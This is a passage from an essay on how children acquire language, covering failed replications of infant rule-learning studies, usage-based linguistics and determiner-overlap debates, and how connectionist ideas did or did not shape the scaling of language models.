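Pooled results from 25 years of research on learning from spoken material seem to provide stronger evidence of learning in infants, but they show signs that failed experiments have gone unpublished. Infants can probably pick up syllable statistics, though less reliably than the first experiments suggested.

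Rule learning at first seemed to be in a similar position. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. Infants did better with speech than with tones or shapes, seemingly because speech was meaningful to them. They also learned from other meaningful things, such as pictures of dogs. Many of the published successes had very low p-values, which would be unlikely if they were all flukes, but this doesn't show how many failures went unpublished or how much they would have reduced the average.

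Direct replications have been much less successful. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, used the original recordings to repeat the second experiment with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants listened to the familiar pattern for 6.52 seconds and to the other for 6.60, a difference of 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.75 in the original. The researchers calculated that the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

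One laboratory failed to randomise the order of the test sentences, and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. But no laboratory found a difference close to the original one. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic English syllables may have been too strange for Dutch babies, who might have attended to the sounds and missed the pattern. They also mention a 2006 footnote in which LouAnn Gerken reported that seven-month-olds in a pilot study failed to distinguish AAB from ABB.

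The largest test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of language by using syllables chosen to suit babies from many countries. The researchers submitted their methods and analyses for review in advance, and tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. They found strong statistical evidence that there was no effect, and no significant difference between the patterns. Age, hearing more than one language and the method of testing made no difference. Only one of the 31 samples showed any evidence of rule learning. In a follow-up, *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?*, 86 of these infants took the test twice, six months apart, and showed no evidence of learning either time.

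The infant experiment that seemed to count most strongly against connectionist networks has not held up. Listening times may be too crude to reveal what infants know, but in that case they can't support the original claim either. Much of the 1999 debate was about how to explain something that infants of this age may not do, at least not after two minutes of listening.

The new results support the connectionists only to a limited extent. They remove the reason for thinking that infants can extend patterns to new words by seven months, but older children and adults certainly can, and a theory of the adult mind still has to explain that.

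### "Learning rediscovered"

Bates and Elman (1996) drew a much wider conclusion from the Rochester experiment in *Learning Rediscovered*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*. They wrote that the Rochester researchers "have proven that babies can learn", and presented this as a blow to Chomsky and his followers, who they believed had denied that people use general statistical procedures to acquire language. One nativist, Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, had even proposed that scientists stop using the word "learning".

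Bates and Elman's argument against the poverty of the stimulus had several parts. People's knowledge of grammar may not be as perfect as Chomsky assumed. Neural networks can find regularities in imperfect input, and large collections of real speech contain many of them. The remaining doubt was whether infants had enough memory and attention to use these regularities, and Bates and Elman thought the new experiment had removed it.

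This was a fair reply to anyone who thought babies couldn't pick up statistics at all, and later evidence supports a weaker form of it. But no nativist believed that English babies are born knowing words like "baby". Later letters to *Science* were mostly arguments about whether the result should have surprised anyone, and McClelland and Plaut remarked that nobody had admitted to being surprised.

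Emergentists claimed that general-purpose learning accounts for much of language acquisition. Saffran and colleagues said it was unclear whether they had found a general mechanism or one specific to language. Later experiments found statistical learning in other senses and other species, which favours a general mechanism and so supports the emergentists. But the mechanism can't be sufficient for language on its own, because those other species don't acquire grammar.

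The invented language made even finding words unusually easy. All its words had three syllables, and in some later experiments infants failed when the words varied in length. One-syllable words are a particular problem. A drop in probability is easy to notice between two higher values, but in "the dog ran off" every transition between syllables crosses a word boundary, so there may be no clear drop. Real speech has stress, pauses and meaning to make up for this. Models trained on recordings of a child's experience are a better way to find out how much real speech offers.

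The Rochester experiment is even further from showing that infants can learn grammar from statistics. The infants needed only to track which syllables came next to each other, which is not enough to handle agreement across a relative clause. Elman's networks could do more than track adjacent items, but the experiment gives no evidence that infants can.

Early learning also does not show that the learner is free of inborn bias. Aslin and Saffran (2025) describe the experiment in retrospect as a test of unsupervised learning, which means learning from exposure without being given correct answers. Aslin and Newport (2012) point out that such a learner has to choose among infinitely many structures that fit what it has heard. The infants could in principle have compared each syllable with the one five places earlier, but something led them to favour neighbouring syllables. If newborns already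 have this preference, it is probably at least partly inborn. Saffran and colleagues had themselves suggested that some of early development might depend on "innately biased statistical learning mechanisms rather than innate knowledge".

Bates and Elman accepted this too, and wrote that the result did not justify a return to the blank slate. As evidence, they pointed out that small changes to a network's initial design could determine whether it could learn a language at all. One of the two works they cited was Elman's 1993 study of starting small, whose result Rohde and Plaut later failed to reproduce.

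## Usage-based linguistics and records of children's speech

Other researchers studied diaries and recordings of what children say at home to find out how a child gets from words to grammar. Many of them support usage-based linguistics, a family of theories in which children build grammar by generalising from the utterances they hear and use. Like the emergentists, these researchers deny that grammar is inborn.

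The psychologist Michael Tomasello gave the best-known account of how this works in children. In *First steps toward a usage-based theory of language acquisition* (2001), he argued that children begin with different units from adults and that researchers have to find those units by looking at what children say. Nativists such as Pinker had assumed that a child's determiners, nouns and verbs belong to the same categories as an adult's, even if the child knows fewer words.

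### From "What's that?" to a pattern for questions

The units are constructions, which pair a form with a meaning. A word is a construction, and so is "What's that?", which a child can use to find out what something is called without knowing that the phrase contains a verb. A construction can also have open slots. The linguists Paul Kay and Charles Fillmore studied "What's X doing Y?", as in "What's this fly doing in my soup?" The speaker is complaining that the fly is there at all, not asking about its activities, and this meaning belongs to the whole pattern rather than to any single word.

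Adele Goldberg applied the idea to the most general patterns of grammar. In "She sneezed the napkin off the table", the sentence pattern conveys that she made the napkin move, since "sneeze" doesn't normally describe moving something. On this view, words and abstract sentence patterns are the same kind of thing, and a child doesn't need a separate system of rules.

A child learning to ask questions might first pick up "What's that?" as a whole. After also learning "What's this?" and "What's in there?", the child might notice that these questions begin the same way and serve the same purpose. The child would then form the frame "What's X?" and could use it to ask questions they have never heard. The frame "Where's X?" would develop alongside it. Later the child would compare these frames with questions such as "Where can we sit?" and arrive at a general pattern: a question word, then an auxiliary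 verb such as "is" or "can", then the subject and the rest of the question.

Joan Bybee, another usage-based linguist, distinguishes two kinds of frequency that affect this process. Token frequency is how often a particular expression occurs, and type frequency is how many different expressions fit a pattern. If a child hears "What's that?" 500 times and nothing else that starts with "What's", the phrase has a token frequency of 500, but the frame "What's X?" has a type frequency of 1. The child then has no reason to think that "that" is replaceable. Hearing 20 different endings a few times each would show the child that the ending can vary. High type frequency encourages people to extend a pattern, while high token frequency strengthens a single expression. English speakers add "-ed" to new verbs because it already applies to thousands of others, and the irregular form "went" survives because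 people use it so often.

The competition model, which Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney developed in the 1980s, applies similar reasoning to comprehension. Listeners rely most on the cues that are usually available and usually right in their language. When asked who did the kicking in "The pencil kicked the cow", English speakers tend to choose the pencil because it comes first. Italian speakers who hear the equivalent sentence tend to choose the cow because it is animate, and because Italian's freer word order makes position a less reliable cue. Experience sets the strength of each cue, much as training sets the weights in a network, so this is the usage-based theory closest to connectionism.

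### How frequency is supposed to limit errors

Children sometimes take a pattern too far or get part of it wrong. Adam, one of the three children in Roger Brown's records, asked "What he can ride in?" Usage-based linguists think frequency corrects such errors in two ways. Through entrenchment, the more often a child hears a word in its usual patterns, the odder it sounds in any other. Through pre-emption, the child keeps hearing "What can he ride in?" where "What he can ride in?" would have meant the same thing, and eventually concludes that people don't use the second form.

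Evidence from children's questions fits this account reasonably well. In 2000 Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine reported that Adam was more likely to get the word order of a question right when it used a combination of question word and auxiliary that his mother used often. If he had been applying a general rule for moving the auxiliary, he should have done equally well with every combination.

Children also say things like "Don't giggle me", using "giggle" to mean "make giggle". People find this error less jarring with "giggle" than with the more common "laugh", as entrenchment predicts. *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations* examined such errors in English, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and the Mayan language K'iche', using animations for 60 verbs to elicit such sentences from children aged four to six. Its model learned from ratings of the verbs' meanings as well as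 from how often the verbs occur in each form, so frequency may be only part of the explanation.

### Verbs that go their own way

In 1992 Tomasello published his first major evidence, a diary of his daughter's speech up to about her second birthday. Almost half of the 162 verbs and verb-like words she used appeared in only one kind of sentence pattern, and more than two-thirds appeared in only one or two. At a time when she used "cut" only in "Cut X", she used "draw" in "Draw X", "Draw X on Y" and "Draw X for Y". If she had known a general pattern for saying what somebody acts on and for whom, she could have used it with both verbs. Tomasello concluded that each verb was an island with its own small grammar.

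The verb islands did have open slots. Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues point out in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?* (2013) that Tomasello credited children with a general category of nouns from early on. In 1993 Tomasello and Olguin found that children aged 20 to 26 months could use an invented noun in contexts where they had never heard it.

A diary of one child can't show what she was unable to say. If she never said whom she was cutting something for, perhaps she never wanted to. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching children invented verbs. In experiments by Tomasello and Patricia Brooks, children heard sentences such as "The sock is tamming" while a toy bear did something to the sock. An experimenter then made a toy dog do the same to a car and asked, "What's the doggie doing?" An adult could easily answer "He's tamming the car". Two-year-olds rarely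 did, although they used familiar verbs this way. Children gave such answers much more often over the next two years. Nameera Akhtar taught children invented verbs in strange word orders, as in "Elmo the car gopping". Four-year-olds usually corrected the order, while younger children often copied it.

Experiments on comprehension provide evidence against the claim that early grammar is tied to individual verbs. In 2006 Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart played 21-month-olds sentences such as "The duck is gorping the bunny" alongside two videos. The children looked longer at the video in which the duck acted on the bunny, so they seemed to apply some knowledge of English word order to a verb they had never heard. Usage-based researchers replied that the procedure included practice sentences with familiar verbs, and found that German children of the same age succeeded only after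 such practice. Looking at the matching video takes less knowledge than building a sentence, so the comprehension and speech results may both be right. In that case, the claim applies mainly to how children speak.

### Tracing new sentences back to old ones

Elena Lieven and colleagues developed the traceback method to find out how novel a child's sentences are. Researchers record a child intensively, set aside the last sessions, and try to build each utterance in them from phrases and frames in the earlier recordings. Hartmann, Koch and Quick (2021) give "What's that?" and "What's X?" as examples of these phrases and frames in *The traceback method in child language acquisition research*. If a child has already said "What's that?", "What's this?" and "Mummy's hat", "What's Mummy's hat?" requires only one substitution.

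Lieven, Salomo and Tomasello (2009), in *Two-year-old children's production of multiword utterances*, applied the method to four children recorded for six weeks from their second birthdays. In the two hours set aside for testing, they could match between 78% and 92% of each child's multiword utterances to earlier material. Between 62% and 91% of the slots they needed were for expressions that refer to people or things. As the children's sentences got longer, the researchers needed a wider range of slots to account for them.

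These numbers show that two-year-olds could have produced most of their sentences by making small changes to earlier ones, but not that they did. Speakers who use abstract rules also talk about the same things in the same words every day, so comparable figures for adults would make the percentages easier to interpret. The percentages also depend on how much earlier speech is available for comparison and what counts as a match. *The traceback method and the early constructicon* (Koch, Hartmann and Endesfelder Quick, 2020) uses German recordings to examine how such choices affect the results.

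### What word frequencies predict

The most precise form of the debate concerns "a" and "the". Either can come before almost any singular countable noun, so a child who knows the rule and can say "a dog" can also say "the dog". In 1996 Pine and Martindale proposed measuring this flexibility by overlap, which is the share of nouns used with both words among all the nouns a child uses with either. Overlap is usually only 20% to 40% in recordings of young children. Usage-based researchers took these low figures as evidence that children learn "a" and "the" as parts of particular phrases.

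In *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, Yang (2013) showed that people who know the rule would also get low scores. According to Zipf's law, the second most common word in a sample occurs about half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Eve, another of the three children Brown studied, combined "a" or "the" with 283 different nouns, 831 times in all. For a sample of this size, the law predicts about 134 uses of the most common noun, 13 of the tenth and only one of the 130th. More than half of the nouns would therefore occur about once, and a noun that occurs once can't appear with both words.

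Nouns that occur more often may still appear with only one of the two. People have more reason to mention "the bathroom" than "a bathroom", while "a bath" is more common than "the bath". Among nouns that appeared with both words in the samples, the favourite was about 2.5 times as frequent as the other. If a speaker chooses independently each time with these odds, the chance that a noun used k times appears with both is:

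1 − (5/7)ᵏ − (2/7)ᵏ

This gives 41% for two uses, 61% for three and 97% for ten. Yang averaged a similar calculation over all the nouns in a sample to predict the overlap of a speaker who combines the words freely. He also simulated a child who only repeats pairs remembered from 1.1 million utterances adults had addressed to children.

| Sample | Different nouns | Overlap predicted by the rule | Overlap observed | Overlap predicted by memory alone |
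|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 283 | 25.4% | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Adam | 780 | 33.7% | 32.3% | 27.5% |
| Nina | 660 | 45.1% | 46.7% | 28.6% |
| Published writing | 4,664 | 26.5% | 25.2% | not tested |

The rule predicted the scores well for all six children in the study, while memory alone predicted scores that were too low. The sample of published writing had less overlap than Adam's speech, although professional writers know how to use "a" and "the". The calculation can also detect a lack of flexibility, at least when it is severe. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose teachers used sign language, combined "more" or "give" with 67 other signs. Free combination predicted an overlap of 88%, but Nim's was 44.8%.

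After this, low overlap could no longer count as evidence against a rule. Whether children know the rule from the beginning is another matter.

### Replies and later reanalyses

Pine and colleagues pointed out that some of Yang's samples included speech from children as old as five, an age at which no theory predicts that children differ from adults. They also denied that usage-based linguists think children only repeat remembered pairs. A child with the frames "That's a X" and "On the X" would use many nouns with both "a" and "the" without knowing that the two words belong to one category.

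They compared 12 English children, recorded between the ages of two and three, with the children's own mothers, using the same nouns and the same number of uses of each noun. Until a child had used 50 nouns with "a" or "the", the children's overlap averaged 34% and the mothers' 49%. For nouns that occurred both in this early period and later, the children's overlap rose from 37% to 50%, while the mothers' stayed at 51%. This is better evidence of a change than the original low scores, because neither vocabulary size nor the amount of speech can explain it.

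In *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech*, Meylan, Frank and colleagues (2017) tried to separate what a child could have copied from what they must have generalised. Their statistical model treats each noun as a weighted coin that comes up "the" or "a". A child who relies on memory has a different weight for each noun, depending on what adults have said, whereas a child with a general category has similar weights for all of them. The best data came from recordings of nearly 70% of one child's waking hours between 9 and 25 months. This child generalised little at first, but generalisation increased rapidly from about 24 months.

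Only this child showed an increase by the study's strictest standard. For 16 of the 27 children, the recordings were too sparse for a useful estimate. Three older children seemed to generalise less over time, perhaps because they had overgeneralised at first, producing phrases such as "a sky". The study therefore supports an early period of learning, but the evidence comes mostly from one child.

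In *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024) studied more children but recorded less speech from each. They filmed 64 children for 90 minutes every four months, and counted a child as productive once the child had used each of two nouns with both "a" and "the". Children reached this point at about 30 months on average, about nine months after first using either word. A neural network trained on the parents' speech reached it at about the same stage, and produced combinations that were not in its training data.

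The network shows that a learner can generalise in this way without an inborn category of determiners. The nine-month delay is harder to interpret, because children who talk more have more chances to meet the criterion. When Alhama and colleagues cut each child's first productive session down to the amount of speech in earlier ones, the child met the criterion only 20% of the time. The figure for the earlier sessions, which they stress was zero, had to be zero because they had defined those sessions as the ones before the child met the criterion.

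In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) analysed the same 12 children as Pine and colleagues. They found an average overlap of 25.1%, when a speaker with the rule should have 24.2%. The mothers had a higher overlap, 30.1%, which they attributed to the mothers talking more. Talking more can't explain the difference that Pine and colleagues found after equalising the number of uses. The new analysis also treats each child's recordings as a whole, so it could miss a change in the first few months.

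Children probably use "a" and "the" somewhat less flexibly than adults around their second birthday and catch up within about a year, though Vázquez Martínez and Yang would disagree. Even if they are right, a category in place by age two could still be learned, since by then a child has heard millions of words.

### Reading other people's intentions

Tomasello thinks that a learner that only looks for patterns in speech would not acquire a language, even though such a learner could do everything described so far. *The usage-based theory of language acquisition* describes his proposal that children bring two sets of skills to the task at about the age of one, pattern-finding and intention-reading, both of which evolved before language and for other purposes. Intention-reading includes following someone's gaze, attending to the same thing together and working out what the other person is trying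 to do.

In one of Tomasello's experiments from the 1990s, an adult told a child, "Let's find the toma", and looked through several containers. The adult took out some objects, frowned and put them back, then smiled at another and stopped searching. Children about two years old later picked out that object as the toma. Children who linked the new word with the next object they saw would have chosen one of the rejected objects.

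Learning to use "What's that?" requires the same skill. A child has to realise that the adult is pointing at one particular thing and wants to know its name, and that the child can swap roles and ask the adult. Otherwise the child hears only a string of sounds, without the meaning that the construction pairs with them.

Usage-based linguists differ in how much weight they give to intention-reading. Tomasello considers it essential and thinks it helps explain why other apes don't acquire language. Lieven also treats the knowledge that a child and an adult share about what they are doing as central. Goldberg's account requires some intention-reading too, because pre-emption works only if the listener can tell what the speaker wanted to express. Bybee lists categorisation, chunking, detailed memory, analogy and links between the senses as basic processes, but does not list intention-reading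 separately. Some autistic children acquire good grammar despite difficulties with shared attention, which suggests there may be more than one way to learn it.

Elman's networks had no shared activity to learn from, and large language models also learn the basics of language without it, from text. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) calls such models proofs of concept for usage-based approaches, so the description fits pattern-finding much better than intention-reading. But people choose their words for a reason, so text contains traces of their intentions, and a model may be able to learn from these.

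The choice between "a" and "the" provides a small test of this, because it often depends on what the listener already knows. Vázquez Martínez and Yang counted how often speakers switch from one to the other when they repeat a noun that somebody else has just used. Adults talking to each other switched 21.5% of the time and the 12 children 22.6%. Language models trained on about 10 million words, roughly as many as the children had heard, used "a" and "the" flexibly but typically switched about twice as often as people. Two models trained on 100 million and 30 billion words matched people in both flexibility and switching, so shared activity isn't necessary for passing this test. The test is also fairly easy to pass by accident, since a speaker who switched at random 22% of the time would get about the same score as an adult.

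## Documents that show who influenced whom

Language models learn grammar from text with no grammar built in, much as the emergentists said a general learner could. Emergentist psychology may have inspired the people who built these models, but the similarity could also have arisen independently. Papers, lectures and interviews provide some evidence either way.

The strongest evidence of influence is an explicit statement of where an idea came from. A citation is weaker, because researchers often cite a work for a technique and ignore its theory. Shared training or collaboration shows only that one person could have learned an idea from another. Similarity between ideas is the weakest evidence, since people can reach the same idea independently or take it from an older source. A missing citation is little proof that there was no influence, because researchers rarely cite what they learned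 as students.

### From Elman to speech recognition

Speech recognisers use language models to choose between sentences that sound alike. The standard models of the 2000s counted how often each word followed the few words before it. In their 2010 paper *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues combined these counts with what they called an "Elman network" and cited Elman's 1990 paper.

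Like Elman, they trained their network without tracing errors back through earlier steps. They turned its outputs into proper probabilities, gave it a far larger vocabulary, and trained it on up to 6.4 million words of newspaper text. The most complex versions took several weeks to train. In a test on *Wall Street Journal* sentences read aloud, adding the network to a word-counting model reduced the speech recogniser's word error rate from 13.5% to 11.7%.

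Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged the influence of Elman's network design, which they called "probably the simplest possible version" of a recurrent network and easy to train. They hoped their model would connect language modelling more closely with cognitive science, but didn't discuss how children learn or whether grammar is inborn. Mikolov has also described Elman's work as one of the first widely known attempts to model language with a neural network, but noted that the early work lacked a rigorous comparison with standard methods.

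Elman's design also produced some early evidence that scale helps. In a talk at Google, Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, reported how much the network improved on word counts as the training data increased. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Training words | Perplexity, counts alone | Perplexity, counts and network | Reduction |
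|---|---|---|---|
| 223,000 | 415 | 333 | 20% |
| 675,000 | 390 | 298 | 24% |
| 2.2 million | 331 | 251 | 24% |
| 6.4 million | 283 | 200 | 29% |
| 36 million | 212 | 133 | 37% |

The network had to grow along with the data. In another experiment, Mikolov kept it at 20 hidden units, and its advantage seemed to vanish as the data increased.

Elman reported in 1998 that networks learned a small artificial grammar better from larger samples. Of Elman's work, Mikolov and colleagues cited only the 1990 paper, so their findings resemble the 1998 result without showing its influence. Their measurements came from their own experiments and didn't depend on that result.

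Mikolov also told the Google audience that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is in principle a language-modelling problem. A good enough model would assign high probability to sensible replies. But Mikolov ended the talk by asking whether the field was any closer to "intelligent language models", without claiming that it was.

### "Brute force alone"

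A year after Mikolov's first paper, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of a text (*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2011). The network had 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million adjustable weights, about 700 times as many as Elman's 1991 network. Training took about five days on eight graphics processors, and as far as they knew, it was the largest application of a recurrent network at the time.

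They changed the design so that each character selected its own pattern of connections between one hidden state and the next. This let their network combine a letter with what came before it more easily than Elman's could. For example, the letter "i" probably begins the ending "-ing" when it follows "fix" or "break", but not in most other places.

After training on about 100 megabytes of text, the network produced mostly real words and fairly grammatical sentences. It could close a bracket it had opened 30 characters earlier. But the sentences made little sense. One of the better continuations of "The meaning of life is" was "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

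Sutskever and colleagues found that more data helped only modestly. Moving from 100 megabytes to the full collections of about a gigabyte reduced the average error from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character on Wikipedia and from 1.48 to 1.47 on the *New York Times*. They inferred that a network of this size had already learned most of what it could from the smaller sets. They wrote that with "millions of units and billions of connections", "brute force alone" might improve performance further.

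They meant performance at predicting text, not general AI. In their introduction, they also raised a bolder idea, which they labelled speculative, that compressing text as far as possible requires an understanding "equivalent to intelligence". They cited the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for this claim.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a program gives the next character a probability of p, an ideal code needs log₂(1/p) bits to record it, so a character with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Much of a model's early improvement in prediction comes from learning spelling and grammar. Sutskever and colleagues argued that beyond some point, a model can predict better only by understanding what the text means.

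One argument for expecting intelligence from a network that predicts words came from the theory of data compression. Mikolov and colleagues cited a 1999 paper that proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. Elman's reasons for training networks on prediction had come from psychology.

The 2011 paper's references include Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams on backpropagation and Mikolov's 2010 paper, but not Elman. The omission matters less because Sutskever cited Elman in a 2013 doctoral thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, for the earliest use of a training shortcut that traces errors back only a limited number of steps. Sutskever also credited Mikolov with using the shortcut successfully on real text, and listed an unpublished paper the two wrote together in 2012. Sutskever therefore knew of Elman's work by 2013, and cited it as a contribution to engineering.

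Sutskever didn't yet think that size alone would be enough. In his thesis, he called for much larger hidden states, because a long text describes more people and events than a small network can store. But he also wrote that learning the long-range structure of text and music "will require new ideas".

Hinton, who supervised the thesis, taught this work to students in 2013. His slides, *Recurrent neural networks* (Hinton, 2013), include a test much like Jean Berko's with "rick". The network usually added an "s" after "Sheila thrunge", but after "People thrunge" the most likely next character was a space, so it had apparently applied subject–verb agreement to an invented verb. Hinton told students that the network knew a lot about syntax but that this knowledge was "not modular". He also told them that recurrent networks improved faster than other methods as the data grew.

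An emergentist could have given much of this lecture. The slides credit Mikolov and never mention Elman, but Hinton helped found the approach, so he hardly needed to learn it from Elman.

Sutskever later became one of OpenAI's most influential scientists, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). In 2017 he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz trained a network there to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do so. The network combined the 2011 paper's character-specific connections with memory units. Radford and Sutskever also co-wrote the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, which used a transformer instead.

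Documents therefore connect Elman's technical work to GPT, first through an acknowledged influence and then through citations and shared authors. Later work kept a way of predicting sequences, but by 2018 it had dropped even the recurrent network.

### Hinton, McClelland and the psychologists at DeepMind

Hinton and Rumelhart worked together before Elman built his network. According to Stanford HAI, Hinton suggested making reducing error an explicit goal, and Rumelhart then worked out how to send the error signal backwards. Elman's simulations and Hinton's later work both grew out of this collaboration, so they would resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other.

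Sutskever has acknowledged a debt to connectionism in general. In a 2014 talk, he argued that a neuron can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second, so a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in that time. In a retrospective talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he suggested that connectionism had been the core idea behind training large models on text. He reasoned that if artificial neurons are even roughly like biological ones, there is reason to believe that a very large network could do most of what people do.

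This is the clearest case of a leading believer in scaling acknowledging an influence. But the argument depends on comparing neurons, and would be much the same without research on how children learn verbs.

Hinton's recent remarks on language are closer to the emergentists' position. In his Nobel interview of October 2024, transcribed in *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024), he said that Chomsky's school was wrong to deny that language models understand, and that neural networks are now "much better at processing language" than anything the school had produced. A year later he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that language models start with "no innate knowledge of language" and that universal grammar, Chomsky's name for what all human languages share because of an inborn language faculty, doesn't exist.

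Hinton used the success of language models as evidence against Chomsky. Chomsky disagrees, and Fortune (2023) quotes his view that such programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language". Hinton's remarks don't show that doubts about inborn grammar had led him to expect the models to succeed.

Hinton's own timeline suggests that connectionist beliefs weren't enough to produce optimism about scaling. In 2023, after more than four decades of work on neural networks, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had long expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) admits missing the power of Hinton's approach at the time and asks whether Hinton had grasped it himself.

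Several psychologists and their students later joined AI laboratories. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut used a recurrent network to model everyday routines such as making coffee, and Botvinick later became a research leader at DeepMind. Andrew Lampinen joined DeepMind after a doctorate with McClelland. Felix Hill, who came from computational linguistics, was already working there.

All three wrote a 2019 paper with McClelland and others about a simulated agent that followed written instructions in a virtual room. The agent handled new instructions better if its training had included more words and objects, and if it saw the room from its own moving viewpoint rather than a fixed one. The paper suggested that networks may generalise more systematically if, like children, they learn from richly varied experience.

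Gwern's 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis cites a 2019 paper by Hill and colleagues, probably this one, among dozens of examples of the benefits of scale. This is probably the closest that emergentist psychology came to a direct role in the scaling debate. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 by 2019, so the paper came too late to have started the trend toward scaling.

The same people also had doubts about scaling text models alone. In 2020 McClelland, Hill and three others argued that language models of the time relied on the right general principles but focused too narrowly on language. They wanted future systems to understand situations and to have a separate fast-learning memory, as humans do.

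Gwern saw a similar difference between laboratories. DeepMind drew heavily on neuroscience, and in Gwern's view it expected to find the right algorithms for each part of the brain in turn and then enlarge them. OpenAI bet that simple, existing methods would be enough if scaled up. If this is right, the laboratory with closer ties to psychology had less faith in scale. But this is an outsider's reading, and it fits DeepMind imperfectly, since Gwern also counts its co-founder Shane Legg among the early believers in scaling.

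McClelland said he had never thought of building an AI, which is the most direct evidence against a simple story of inspiration. He also told Stanford HAI that influence now runs in the opposite direction, with recent AI a source of ideas about the mind.

McClelland wrote a 2024 study with Lampinen, Hill and others at DeepMind. If some A are B and all B are C, people find it hard to say whether any C are A. They do better when A, B and C are cows, Herefords and mammals. The researchers found that language models are also more accurate with familiar content, and that both models and people tend to accept a believable conclusion even when it doesn't follow.

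### A single learning algorithm

Emergentist ideas also led to optimism about AI through brain research. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex carries out the same basic operation, and that what a part does depends mainly on its connections. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, popularised this idea in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. If the brain learns to see, hear and speak using one procedure, AI researchers may need to discover only one.

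Andrew Ng, who later co-founded the Google Brain project, called this the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. *Wired* reported in 2013 that Ng had come across the theory about seven years earlier and that it had revived his hope of seeing progress towards AI. In his lectures, Ng illustrated it with experiments in which animals' auditory cortex learned to process vision, including the experiments on rewired ferrets that *Rethinking Innateness* had also used.

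This debt is explicit and concerns expectations about AI as well as technique. But Ng and the emergentists drew on the same experiments, and *Wired* traced Ng's version to Hawkins. Ng also had a personal link to San Diego through Michael Jordan, who supervised his doctorate and had been a student of Rumelhart's. Ng later hired Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. This chain of teachers and employers connects Rumelhart with one of the best-known believers in scaling, but such chains are easy to find in a small field, and Jordan himself became a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

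Nor did the single-algorithm idea give Ng a short timeline. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain starts with a general learning system and acquires most of its specialised circuits through experience. Cannell contrasted this with the view, common in evolutionary psychology, that evolution built many specialised modules, and wrote that the two views lead to different predictions about how people will create general AI. In 2022 Cannell forecast, based on comparisons between the training of brains and neural networks, that general AI would probably arrive by 2032.

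Cannell's argument resembles that of *Rethinking Innateness*, though Elman and his co-authors were more cautious about how uniform the cortex is. The resemblance alone can't show that Cannell got the argument from the book, especially since Mountcastle and Hawkins had published similar ideas.

Gwern's essay cites Cannell's by title. It defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that, once researchers have a design they can apply almost uniformly, "like the brain", they need only train ever larger versions, and it gives Cannell and Hawkins as examples. This citation is good evidence that ideas about a uniform, adaptable cortex had become part of the case for scaling.

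Developmental psychologists are harder to find in Gwern's essay. Gwern credits connectionist pioneers only in general terms, and names Hans Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei as the people who foresaw what happened. None of them belonged to the emergentist group, and Moravec was a roboticist whose best-known argument was about hardware.

### Other origins of scaling optimism

In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1 billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that such machines would become affordable in the 2020s. His argument relies on researchers finding suitable programs once they have the hardware, but it does not require a theory of how children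 learn. Gwern, who had once thought such reasoning "smacked of numerology", came to regard it as remarkably accurate.

Another tradition came from speech recognition, where Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM replaced hand-written linguistic rules with statistics from recordings and text from the 1970s onwards. Jelinek became famous for saying that the recogniser improved whenever a linguist left the group. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, trained several simple programs to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". The programs were still improving at a billion words of training text, and adding data often helped more than switching to a better program.

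By 2010 the belief in more data was so common that Mikolov and colleagues complained about it. "Popular belief says that more data is all we need", they wrote, and they presented their neural network as proof that better models mattered too. Many engineers had therefore come to trust in more data through models that counted words and did not use neural networks. Like the emergentists, they distrusted hand-written grammar, but they had reached that view by measuring recognition errors.

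In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised from work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs for these tasks. This helped at first, but general methods that used growing computing power did better in the long run. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

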